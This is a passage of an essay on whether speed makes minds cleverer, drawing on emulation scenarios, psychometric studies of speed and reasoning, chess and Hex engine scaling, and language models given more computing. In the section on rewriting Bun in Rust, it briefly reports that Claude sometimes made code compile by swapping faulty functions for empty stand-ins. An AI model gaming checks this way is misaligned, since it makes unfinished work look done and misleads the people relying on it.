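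According to his summary, his critics made their own calculation. The world has had about a thousand AI researchers at any one time. If a million emulations replaced them, each a hundred times as good as the average researcher and a million times as fast, the field would receive a hundred billion times as much effort and make three centuries of progress in a tenth of a second.

Hanson found several mistakes in this. Those million emulations would cost as much to run as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. Copies of a star researcher might not be stars in another field. Most innovation doesn't come from formal research. Where economists have measured how progress depends on the number of researchers, it seems to grow more like the square root of that number, so four times as many researchers produce only twice as much progress.

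The square root is easy to test. The table assumes that when emulations arrive, ordinary AI still needs 150 years of progress at the old rate, and it leaves out time spent waiting for experiments.

| Research effort compared with before | Calendar time if progress is proportional to effort | Calendar time if progress follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 55 days | 4.7 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 79 minutes | 55 days |
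| 100,000,000,000 times | 0.05 seconds | 4 hours |

For the critics' imaginary team, Hanson's own rule gives about four hours, which is roughly what he was arguing against. So he can't rely on the square root alone, and his point about cost matters more. A cheaper team of a million ordinary researchers at 1,000 times human speed would supply the effort in the middle row in 55 calendar days, or 150 years of their own time.

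The rule may also be too pessimistic about speed, because faster researchers help more than extra ones with work that must be done in sequence. Hanson still expects disappointing returns from both.

He also argued that fast researchers would speed up most other fields as well as AI. That would not reduce the number of doublings in the era, but it could shorten the era itself. If everything sped up together, ten doublings might take ten days, which a typical emulation would experience as only 27 years.

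The disagreement is about whether research on minds advances as fast as the economy grows or as fast as the researchers can think. An economy can't grow faster than its factories can build things, but people who study emulated brains need little besides computers and time. The critics therefore have the better case, which is that the era would be short in calendar time. But it could easily be shorter than Hanson expects and still last several lifetimes for the minds in it.

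In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson speculated about what might end the emulation era. He pointed out that around the middle of each past era, people developed new ways of calculating and communicating that made the next era possible. Foragers developed reasoning and language, farmers developed mathematics and writing, and industrial societies developed computers and digital communication. Emulations might invent a language for brain states, which would let them share thoughts directly and use extra hardware to calculate new ones. He called this a crude speculation from only three examples. If it happened, the emulations would have found a way around the limits of the human design without fully understanding that design.

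### Great size against great speed

Minds that can't be redesigned might still try to grow, but a mind can't be both as large as it likes and as fast as it likes. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and light travels about 3 million times faster. Suppose that a machine as wide as a brain, about 15 centimetres, sends its signals at the speed of light. It can think up to 3 million times faster than a brain before the delay between its two sides takes up a larger share of each thought than it does in our heads. A machine ten times as wide has ten times the delay, so it can gain only a tenth as much speed. As a formula,

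greatest speedup = 3,000,000 ÷ width in brain-widths

| Width of the machine | Time for light to cross it | Greatest speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 15 centimetres (a brain) | 0.5 billionths of a second | 3,000,000 |
| 1.5 metres | 5 billionths of a second | 300,000 |
| 150 metres | 0.5 millionths of a second | 3,000 |
| 15 kilometres | 50 millionths of a second | 30 |
| 450 kilometres | 1.5 thousandths of a second | 1 |

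The limit is only approximate. Signals in real cables travel slower than light in empty space, but designers can put parts that communicate often close together, so that few signals have to cross the whole machine.

Giving up speed for size can still be worthwhile, because a machine ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume. Yudkowsky's beings were meant to be both fast and gigantic, and at 1,000 times human speed they could be. A mind at that speed could be 450 metres wide, with room for 27 billion brains, whereas one at a million times human speed could be only 45 centimetres wide, with room for 27. Engineers would also have to power and cool the machinery, and nobody knows whether more of it would make a human mind cleverer.

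Distance affects groups of fast minds in the same way. Light needs at least 67 thousandths of a second to travel halfway around the Earth. At 1,000 times human speed, someone who sent a question to the other side of the planet would wait more than two minutes for the answer. At a million times, the wait would be about a day and a half. Alexander calculates that an hour's flight from New York to Los Angeles would feel like forty days at 1,000 times human speed.

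This is one reason to expect emulations to crowd into a few dense cities, as Hanson predicts.

### How near brain emulation is in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. In 2016 Alexander wrote that the field was still struggling with nematode worms, which have only a few hundred neurons. The leading project, OpenWorm, was then "reluctant to make bold claims" that its simulation behaved like a real worm.

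Brain mapping has gone better since then. In 2024 a team published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Researchers have used it to build simplified simulations that reproduce a few responses, such as those involved in feeding. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing around 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and fills more than a million cubic millimetres.

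Besides the wiring, Hanson's method requires knowing the internal state of each part of the brain and having a good model of how each part behaves. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nematode since 1986, but it has not been enough to produce a faithful emulation.

Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived. Alexander thought AI would probably come first, because engineers usually build a technology before anyone understands the biology that does the same job. They built cars without artificial muscles and aeroplanes without flapping wings. He complained that Hanson had set aside surveys in which AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within fifty years, and relied instead on informal conversations with experts. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist when emulation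 would be possible.

Developments since then support Alexander's view. AI has advanced much faster than Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries implied, while emulation is still limited to partial models of very small brains. If human-level AI comes first, the first emulations will have to compete with it, and the conditions for Hanson's era may never exist.

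## People who think faster, and people given more time

People differ in how quickly they think, a drug can make them slightly faster, and an examiner can give them more time. Nobody can run a person at 1,000 times normal speed, but psychologists have studied speed and ability in humans for over a century, much longer than anyone has studied them in machines.

### Speed and level

Psychologists who design intelligence tests distinguish speed from level. Speed is how quickly someone gets through items that almost anyone could do. Level, which some psychologists call power, is how hard an item can be before the person fails it even with unlimited time.

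The distinction became important when examiners began to test people in groups. As Nummenmaa (1960) explains in *Factors of Level and Speed of Intelligence*, early examiners tested one person at a time and usually set no time limit. Group tests needed one for practical reasons, so a slow worker could lose marks on items she was able to solve. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike listed level and speed as separate attributes of intelligence, and thought speed shouldn't count for much if it proved independent of level. His British rival Charles Spearman believed a single general factor lay behind both, and called it "a most grave error" to think that some people are slow but clear thinkers.

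L. L. Thurstone, another American psychologist, gave level an exact definition. A person's chance of solving an item depends on the item's difficulty and the time allowed. More time raises the chance, but only toward a limit. Thurstone defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which the chance would be one half in infinite time. Infinite time can't be tested, but he pointed out that one can estimate the limit from results at shorter times. His definition is nearly the same as the test of giving a slower mind unlimited time.

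In the psychologist Hans Eysenck's model, level is not a separate ability. People differ instead in speed, carelessness and persistence, meaning their willingness to keep looking for an answer. His graph shows three people who perform differently on a test but would all reach the same result with enough time. If he was right, a fast and patient mind could do anything on the test that a clever one could. But it might need an enormous speedup if harder items took exponentially longer, as locks with more switches take exponentially longer to open.

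Porebski tried to measure level by letting people take a few difficult problems home. When Vincent repeated the study, everyone who had seriously tried to solve the problems had succeeded, so the scores measured persistence. This fits Eysenck's model but supports it only weakly, because the people who would have failed may have looked at the problems and not seriously tried.

### Quick reactions and intelligence scores

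In a typical reaction-time task, a person presses a key as soon as a signal appears. Almost nobody gets it wrong, so people differ mainly in how long they take. *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* combined 19 studies of 3,767 people and found a correlation of −0.28 between cognitive ability and average response time, meaning that people with higher scores tend to respond faster. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 8%.

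*Binet's Error* describes an obvious explanation for why some people are cleverer than others, which is that people are like computers that all run the same program, some on faster processors. If speed fully explained human cleverness, a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours would be cleverer than any person who has ever lived.

The correlation doesn't show this, because a brain in good condition could be both quick and clever without either causing the other. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) note in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* that reaction time also predicts death better than high blood pressure or obesity does. Yet nobody expects to live longer by training to react faster. Schirner and colleagues also point out that people who improve their processing speed through training don't get better at tasks they haven't practised.

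The "worst performance rule" is another problem for the faster-processor explanation. Everyone's response times vary from one trial to the next, and the meta-analysis found that a person's slowest responses predict ability better than the fastest ones. The correlation was −0.33 for slow responses and −0.18 for fast ones. A faster processor should shorten both. Perhaps lapses of attention slow less able people more often, although the time needed to see the signal and move a finger could also obscure differences among the fastest responses.

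*How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023) tried to separate basic reaction speed from the time people need to make a choice. The researchers gave 200 people a timed reasoning test and a task in which a plus sign appeared in a rectangle and participants had to press the matching key. The average response took 263 milliseconds with one rectangle and 402 with four. After the researchers statistically removed the effect of the time limit on the reasoning test, basic speed barely correlated with reasoning (−0.07). The extra time people needed as the number of rectangles grew correlated much more strongly (−0.48).

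Someone who doubts that speed matters can cite this result as evidence that raw quickness was irrelevant. A defender of the faster-processor explanation can answer that basic speed mostly reflects how fast people see and move, and that the extra time for each choice is the best available measure of processor speed.

### The nicotine experiment

A better way to find out whether speed causes intelligence is to make people faster and test them again. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues did this in *Faster, but not smarter* (*Intelligence*, 2018). They tested 47 people once with nicotine, given through the skin, and once with a placebo, so each person served as their own comparison. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was getting nicotine.

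The researchers measured speed with the Sternberg memory scanning task, in which people memorise a short list of digits and then decide whether another digit was on it. They recorded reaction times and the delay before the P3, an electrical brain response that appears roughly a third of a second after a person sees something relevant to the task. The P3 helps distinguish faster processing in the brain from faster movement. Participants also took an intelligence test.

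The figures come from *Faster equals smarter?*, an earlier conference abstract by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if nicotine had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The last column gives the estimated share of the variation in scores that nicotine accounts for.

| Measure | Effect of nicotine | p-value | Variation explained |
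|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 0.026 | 8% |
| Delay before the P3 | Shorter | 0.010 | 12% |
| Intelligence score | No significant change | 0.078 | 5% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories that greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggested that the brain's structure may affect both, which would explain why quick people tend to be more intelligent even though making someone quicker doesn't raise their intelligence.

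This conclusion is stronger than the results support. The intelligence result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the estimated effect was not much smaller than the effect on reaction time. The result is compatible with either no change or a small real one.

The experiment was probably also too small to detect the effect it was looking for. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* found that nicotine improves various kinds of performance by 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations. Suppose that nicotine made the participants faster by 0.3 standard deviations, and that the whole correlation of 0.28 existed because speed causes intelligence. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, the expected gain would be

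0.3 × 0.28 × 15 ≈ 1.3 points.

If people's scores on two sittings of the test correlate at 0.85, which is typical, a study with 47 participants would find a significant gain of this size less than one time in five. The experiment is therefore evidence that a little extra speed doesn't bring a large gain in intelligence, but it can't rule out a modest one.

Nicotine also improves attention and memory, so it is not a pure speedup either, and even a clear rise in intelligence scores would have been hard to interpret. A small 1994 study, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, did find that people scored higher on a reasoning test when they smoked than when they didn't. But smokers know whether they are smoking, and going without a cigarette may have lowered their other score.

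### Reasoning tests without a time limit

The test in the smoking study was a version of Raven's matrices, one of the most widely used tests of abstract reasoning. Each item is a pattern with a piece missing. The person must work out the pattern's rules and choose the piece that fits. The items get harder as the test goes on, but they require no special knowledge.

Psychologists still disagree about how much speed and level each contribute to differences in intelligence, as Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman (2022) note in *Process differences as a function of test modifications*, a meta-analysis of the advanced version of Raven's test with and without tighter time limits. Under a time limit, people lose marks mostly on the last items, which slow workers rush or never reach. Extra time should therefore help a slow worker who can solve those items, and do little for someone who reached them but didn't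 know how to solve them. Borter and colleagues describe a study of a timed Raven's test that supports this. People who were quick at finding target symbols were less affected by the time limit, but they were no better at reasoning once the researchers had separated out the limit's effect.

If extra time helps only some people, it should change how people rank. Nummenmaa collected correlations between standard-time and unlimited-time scores on some early group tests.

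| Test | Correlation between timed and untimed scores |
|---|---|
| Army Alpha (two studies) | 0.95 and 0.97 |
| Terman Group Test | 0.93 |
| National Intelligence Test | 0.83 |
| Otis Advanced | 0.58 |

Unlimited time hardly changed how people ranked on the Army Alpha, which the US Army used to test recruits in the First World War, but it changed the ranking a good deal on the Otis test. These comparisons exaggerate how similar the timed and untimed results are, because the untimed score includes every item the person had already solved within the limit. They also don't show how much people improved, since the correlation between the two scores would be perfect even if everyone gained ten marks from the extra time.

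Nummenmaa also found that when psychologists timed each item of a reasoning test separately, people's working speed had about zero correlation with the level they reached. This looks odd beside the research on reaction times, because if clever people react faster, they might be expected to reason faster as well.

Schirner and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They analysed the results of 1,176 young adults who took a 24-item test based on Raven's matrices without a time limit. People with higher intelligence scores reached the correct answer sooner than others on the first eight items, but took longer on the remaining sixteen. The researchers compared response times on each item separately, so the result can't be due to better reasoners seeing more of the hard items, which they did because the test ended after five wrong answers in a row. The two tendencies could roughly cancel out when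 response times are averaged over easy and hard items.

A hard item consists of several smaller problems, and the solver has to remember the answer to one while working on the next. Schirner and colleagues built computer models of 650 participants' brains and connected each to a simulated circuit for making decisions. When their inputs were more synchronised, the circuits took longer to decide but made fewer mistakes. The models show only one way brains could trade speed for accuracy, because the researchers chose how the circuit works.

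The study had no time limit, yet the weaker reasoners answered the hard items sooner. Eysenck would have said that they lacked persistence and might have succeeded if they had kept trying. They may also have run out of ideas, in which case another hour would have been useless. The study can't distinguish these explanations because nobody made the participants continue. Speed wouldn't help in either case, because a person who gives up on a puzzle after a minute would give up after 0.06 seconds at 1,000 times human speed.

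### From a test session to a thousand years

The speed differences in all these studies are tiny compared with those in Hanson's emulation scenario. In the simplest task Borter and colleagues used, the slowest person's average response took about twice as long as the fastest person's. A weak relation between speed and intelligence within that range is poor evidence about what happens at 1,000 times human speed.

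A test session also leaves almost no time to learn. Thurstone's definition treats a person's ability as fixed while the time allowed increases, which is reasonable over an afternoon's test. Over a year, someone who can't solve the hardest matrices could study how such puzzles work, invent a method and practise it. So the point where extra minutes stop helping doesn't show where extra centuries would stop helping. Extra centuries might not help at all, as in Vinge's example of the dog, but people learn far more than dogs do.

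Speed may also contribute to cleverness through working memory, which holds the few things a person can keep in mind at once. Its contents fade within seconds unless the person refreshes them, for example by silently repeating a telephone number. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* describes the argument that processing and refreshing compete for the same limited time. A faster brain would finish each step sooner, leaving more time to refresh, and could keep more items from fading. *Working memory and processing speed training in schizophrenia* mentions models in which speed helps determine working memory capacity, and both help determine reasoning ability. If these models are right, speed and cleverness are not fully separate in a human brain, because someone who can keep more parts of a problem in mind can solve problems that others can't solve in any amount of time.

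But this wouldn't make a sped-up emulation any smarter. If the whole brain runs 1,000 times faster, it refreshes its memories 1,000 times faster, but they also fade 1,000 times faster, so it can maintain only as many as before. To gain capacity this way, an engineer would have to speed up the refreshing without speeding up the fading, which means changing how the mind works as well as how fast it runs.

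## Game programs: what extra speed buys, and how long they stayed at human level

A researcher can give the same game program 1,000 times as much computing per move and count how many more games it wins, an experiment that nobody can do on people.

A faster computer doesn't make a game program play better unless the program uses the extra speed. Around 1950 Alan Turing wrote a chess program that no computer could yet run, so he carried out the steps by hand. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that each move took 15 to 30 minutes, and that the program looked only two moves ahead. A computer from 2017 could do the same work in under five milliseconds, at least 180,000 times faster, but it would choose exactly the same moves. To play better, the program would have to use the saved time to look further ahead.

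### What a speedup adds to look-ahead

Most chess programs search through possible sequences of moves, estimate who is winning at the end of each, and work backwards, assuming that both players choose their best moves.

The number of sequences multiplies with every turn. With 35 legal moves in a typical position, there are 1,225 possible positions after two turns (one by each player) and about 1.5 million after four. So

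extra turns of look-ahead = log(speedup) ÷ log(moves examined per turn)

A program that examines all 35 moves at each turn can look only about two turns further ahead if it runs 1,000 times faster. But it can safely skip many moves. If one reply to a move wins the program's queen, the move is bad and the program needn't check the other replies. In the best case this method, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the number of moves examined per turn to about the square root of 35, or roughly six.

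Stockfish, the best-known chess engine (a program that chooses moves), skips far more moves. Its developers say that version 15.1 examines an average of about 1.5 moves per turn in deep searches. It uses rules of thumb to discard more than 90% of the moves and searches the important lines more deeply, so it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a complete search would find.

| Moves examined per turn | Extra turns from a speedup of 1,000 | From a speedup of 1,000,000 |
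|---|---|---|
| 35 (every legal move) | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 6 (good alpha-beta pruning) | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 1.5 (Stockfish 15.1 in deep searches) | 17 | 34 |

The bottom row depends on ignoring the right moves, and engines have become much better at this. According to *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish wiki, Stockfish 10 has to examine 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49 turns. The comparison is rough, because the two versions skip different moves.

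### Rating points per doubling

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points means about 76%, and 400 means about 91%. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any human, 2882, in 2014.

Thompson and colleagues collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points. For Go, the gain was 246 points. Both come to about 73 points per doubling. The team that built Deep Blue had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling.

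Hardware and software improved together over those decades, so comparing different programs can't fully separate their effects. Giving one engine more time better isolates the effect of speed. The Stockfish figures below come from *Useful data* and are averages over three doublings of time. The first Stockfish figure combines the results of two matches. The figures for Komodo, another strong engine, come from *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum.

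| Engine and starting time | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 10 seconds per game | 131 |
| Stockfish, 60 seconds per game | 73 |
| Komodo, half a second per move | 107 |
| Komodo, 2 seconds per move | 81 |

The gains shrink as thinking time increases. In another TalkChess discussion, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass writes that doubling the thinking time used to add something like 70 Elo points and now adds almost none for the top engines.

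Some of this decline comes from chess itself, because extra thinking time can't beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake. The Stockfish developers report that equally strong engines now draw nearly all their games from balanced openings. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by only 72 points from ordinary openings, but by 164 from positions that favoured one side. Draws don't explain all of the decline, since even from the lopsided positions, a 20% difference in time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 and only 25 to Stockfish 15.

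Game programs gain a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in computing power, which fits the logarithmic rule in Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint". Despite these poor returns, they went from beginner level to far beyond the champions, because their computing power grew about a hundred-million-fold.

Whether the returns are poor also depends on the unit, even in chess, which has an excellent measure of strength. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength. A gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about four. Measured in odds, each tenfold increase in computing has the same proportional effect as the last.

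### Thinking during the game or training before it

Older engines evaluated positions with rules that people had written. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns to evaluate them by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves in a position and estimates who will win. A search then uses the suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search's results, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

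This is an example of speed turning into something like cleverness. The program finds good moves slowly, by searching, and afterwards its network can recognise similar moves immediately.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far computing during training and computing during play can replace each other. He used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved copies of the networks at various stages of training, then let copies trained on the largest board search from 1 to 512 positions per move.

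For every tenfold increase in training, a player needed about 15 times less search to reach the same strength, until there was no search left to remove. A network with a hundredth of the training could therefore play equally well if it searched about 225 times as much. Developers of language models make a similar trade when they let a model reason for longer.

So in Hex a fast player can make up for a good deal of missing training. But it has to repeat the extra search on every move, while training is done once. Jones suggests that search takes less computation because it has to solve only the current position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position. He also found that each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, so the benefit of searching more eventually tapered off.

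While Hex programs were still improving, one with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones noticed that a simple lottery gives the same result. If each program draws a number of random numbers proportional to its computing, and the highest number wins, the program with twice as many draws wins two times in three. He suggests that playing Hex may amount to picking the best strategy from a pool whose size depends on the program's computing. If so, strength at Hex would depend mostly on how many strategies a program can try. He treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

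Hex is a simple game, and the trade-off may be different in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength rises predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago too. But it cautions that this pattern may not hold for Go, chess and shogi, which have many more possible moves.

### Old engines on new computers

Better software can make up for much slower hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern engine would have matched Kasparov on a single home computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors to beat him in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that modern chess algorithms reduce the computing needed by two orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

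The reverse experiment, running an old engine on a new computer, is harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, played 1,000 games against a recent Stockfish on modern hardware and lost every one. Modern hardware wasn't enough to make Rebel competitive, but we can't measure how much it helped from these games because Rebel never even drew.

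A match between closer rivals was more informative. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021, but ordinary processors became only about eight times faster in those years. The experimenter concluded that hardware accounted for 30 to 50% of the engine's progress and software for the rest. Thompson and colleagues attribute much more to computing power, 88% of the variation in chess strength. The two figures cover different periods, but I expect that some of the gains the longer historical comparison attributes to hardware came from software that improved at the same time.

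The value of better software also grew with thinking time. In ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. In one-minute games, it was behind even with eight times as long, and the Stockfish developers put the time needed to match Stockfish 17 at 16 times as long. Two time limits are limited evidence, but the locks with more and more switches followed the same pattern.

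Engineers sometimes give up speed to make a program stronger. In 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. On the same type of processor, the last version without the network examined 2.3 million positions a second, and a 2023 version with it examined 1.3 million. Yet Stockfish 12, the first release to use the network, gained 174 rating points over Stockfish 11 in five-second games. To gain as much from speed alone at that pace, an engine would have had to run two or three times faster.

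The most dramatic claim comes from a participant in *The future of computer chess*, another TalkChess thread, who says that a version of Stockfish from before it used a neural network easily beats Fruit 2.1, a 2005 engine, with a thousandth of the thinking time. He gives no scores and seems to confuse two versions of Stockfish, so the figure needs checking. If it is right, 15 years of better programming improved play more than a 1,000-fold speedup would have.

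With unlimited time, all these engines would play equally well, because each could play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game. But no computer could ever finish such a search.

### Decades to cross the range, much less near the top

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, has estimated how long programs took to pass through the human range in several tasks, including chess, draughts, Go and the video game StarCraft. The dates for these games come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020).

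| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best humans | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (a strong professional) | About 20 |

The early dates are uncertain. AI Impacts found no transparent source for the first chess ratings and found discrepancies in the accounts of draughts. The StarCraft result depends on whether issuing commands quickly counts as skill, since it can win games without better strategy. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a leading professional 5–0, but Korzekwa notes that it compares less well with human players if it isn't allowed to issue commands faster than a person can.

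These decades fit the argument in AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* that the human range is substantial compared with the range below it, rather than the tiny interval in Yudkowsky's diagram. But programs would take a long time to cross a wide range even if nothing within it stopped their progress.

Chess programs show little sign of having paused near the top human level. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts dates the point when programs overtook the best humans to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached a rating of 2902 against Kasparov's 2851. Part of that nine-year gap is the time it took for programs on ordinary computers to play as well as one on a supercomputer. Programs gained about 38 points a year on average between 1957 and 2019. At that rate, the climb from 2500, the minimum rating for a grandmaster, to Carlsen's record takes ten years. A short pause could be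 hidden in the data, though, because Thompson and colleagues switched from games against humans to games between computers in 2006, when a pause at the top human level would have appeared.

In Go, the last stage of progress was much quicker, taking two years. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the European champion in October 2015. The following January, an expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) thought it quite likely that superhuman play was "within reach". In March, as Vazquez Nunez recounts, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. It beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke. Money helped, since AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, and a field that already spends heavily can't repeat a jump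 like that so easily.

Draughts is the one game in the table where programs had little room to improve on the best human. The champion Marion Tinsley had lost only a handful of serious games in four decades when he played the program Chinook in 1994. They drew six games before illness forced him to withdraw. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A program can still get better at beating weaker players, but nobody can beat a perfect one from the normal starting position. Draughts therefore has a natural limit, like Hutter's tic-tac-toe world, and the best human play happens to be close to it.

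Chess engines may now be approaching a limit too, but far above human level. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, released on 31 January 2026, at 3627 in its middle time category. That is the same rating as the version released ten months earlier and only 71 points above Stockfish 14 from 2021, though the newest version gained 29 points in the fastest category. These ratings come from games between engines, so they can't be compared exactly with Carlsen's, but the Stockfish developers consider the gap to humans almost too large to measure.

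### Tasks without a practice board

Games are unusually favourable to fast learners. A program has the exact rules, so it can simulate any position without error. It gets a clear result at the end of each game, and it can play as many games as its computer can run. It doesn't have to wait for a physical process like the cell growth Kelly describes.

Jones's programs went from random moves to perfect play on a 9 × 9 Hex board in just under three hours on one graphics card. He capped training on that board at about two billion samples of play. A person who spent one second on each sample would need 63 years without sleep. A program that learns this way can cross the whole range of human skill in an afternoon, while chess programs took 49 years to cross it when people had to write each improvement by hand.

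Outside games, the time programs took to cross parts of the human range varied. In sorting photographs into categories, they took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). In diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, they began just below expert level and took around ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. This is the clearest case of programs staying near the top of the human range. They couldn't practise against themselves, because the correct diagnosis usually came from pooling several experts' opinions. Pooled opinions also make it hard to recognise a program that has surpassed the experts, but this doesn't explain why programs took a decade to equal them.

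The inference from games to general minds is also weak because board games don't test whether a program can improve the way it learns. AlphaZero got better at playing, but people wrote its learning method, and that method stayed the same however many games the program played. A mildly transhuman mind that wanted to become cleverer would have to improve its own learning method.

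## Language models given more time to think

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers first train it to predict text people have written, and then usually train it on tasks where a program or a person scores its answers. The best models of 2026 are the closest real thing to Yudkowsky's fast minds, though they are well above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

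A large commercial language model typically writes around 100 tokens a second, or about 75 English words. Adults read silently at roughly 240 words a minute and type at about 50, so such a model writes about 19 times faster than people read and 90 times faster than they type. Both speedups are well below the 1,000 times that Hanson assumes for emulations, but anyone who wants more work done can run more copies.

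### Half a million lines in 11 days

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes what speed and copies can do together. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created it, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, and the estimate is his own.)

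Going from a year to 11 days is a 33-fold speedup in calendar time, and most of it came from running about 64 copies of Claude at once. If they all ran day and night, they worked about 17,000 hours in total, whereas three engineers work about 5,400 hours in a year. Each copy would then have achieved only a third as much per hour as an engineer. On the same assumption, each wrote about 11 tokens a second, so the copies must have spent much of their time reading code or waiting for slower programs. One slow search command was enough to freeze the machine's disk for minutes.

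The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days. None of the draft worked, and the copies spent most of the remaining time on some 16,000 compiler errors and then on failing tests.

The project was possible because Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks. The suite was written in a language that didn't depend on Zig or Rust, so Sumner could use it to tell whether the new program behaved like the old one. Claude sometimes made code compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed its instructions. The finished translation introduced 19 known faults, which his team has since fixed. A competent engineer could have had every idea the job required, so it shows what a fast workforce can do without being smarter than such an engineer.

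### Longer reasoning and more attempts

Test-time compute is the computation a trained system uses on one problem, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Developers can use it in two ways.

There are two ways to give a language model more time to think. One is to let it reason for longer before it answers, which is like giving one person more time. Every token takes some computing to produce, so a longer chain of reasoning applies more computing to the problem, and later steps can build on earlier ones. The other is to run the model many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and keep a successful one, much as if many copies of the same person had worked on the problem.

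The value of many attempts follows from a short formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | With 100 attempts | With 10,000 | With 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
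| 0.01% | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A hundred attempts therefore help a lot on a problem the model solves one time in a hundred, but hardly at all on one it solves one time in a million. The formula also holds only if the attempts are independent. If all 100 start from the same mistaken idea, they help little more than a single attempt would.

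Taken literally, the formula implies that any random text generator is a genius, because every finite proof has some tiny chance of appearing. A program that picked tokens at random from 100,000 possibilities would write a particular 1,000-token proof about once in 10^5,000 attempts. This program would count as being as clever as any mathematician under the test of giving the slower mind unlimited time. The test had the same problem with the 100-switch lock.

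Someone also has to identify which attempts succeeded. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an openly available model a set of real software faults to repair. It repaired 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, and the software's own tests showed which repairs worked. Smaller models found the right answer to more than 95% of the mathematics problems they were given at least once in 10,000 attempts. But when the researchers chose an answer without knowing the correct one, by taking the most common answer or asking another model to judge, the results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

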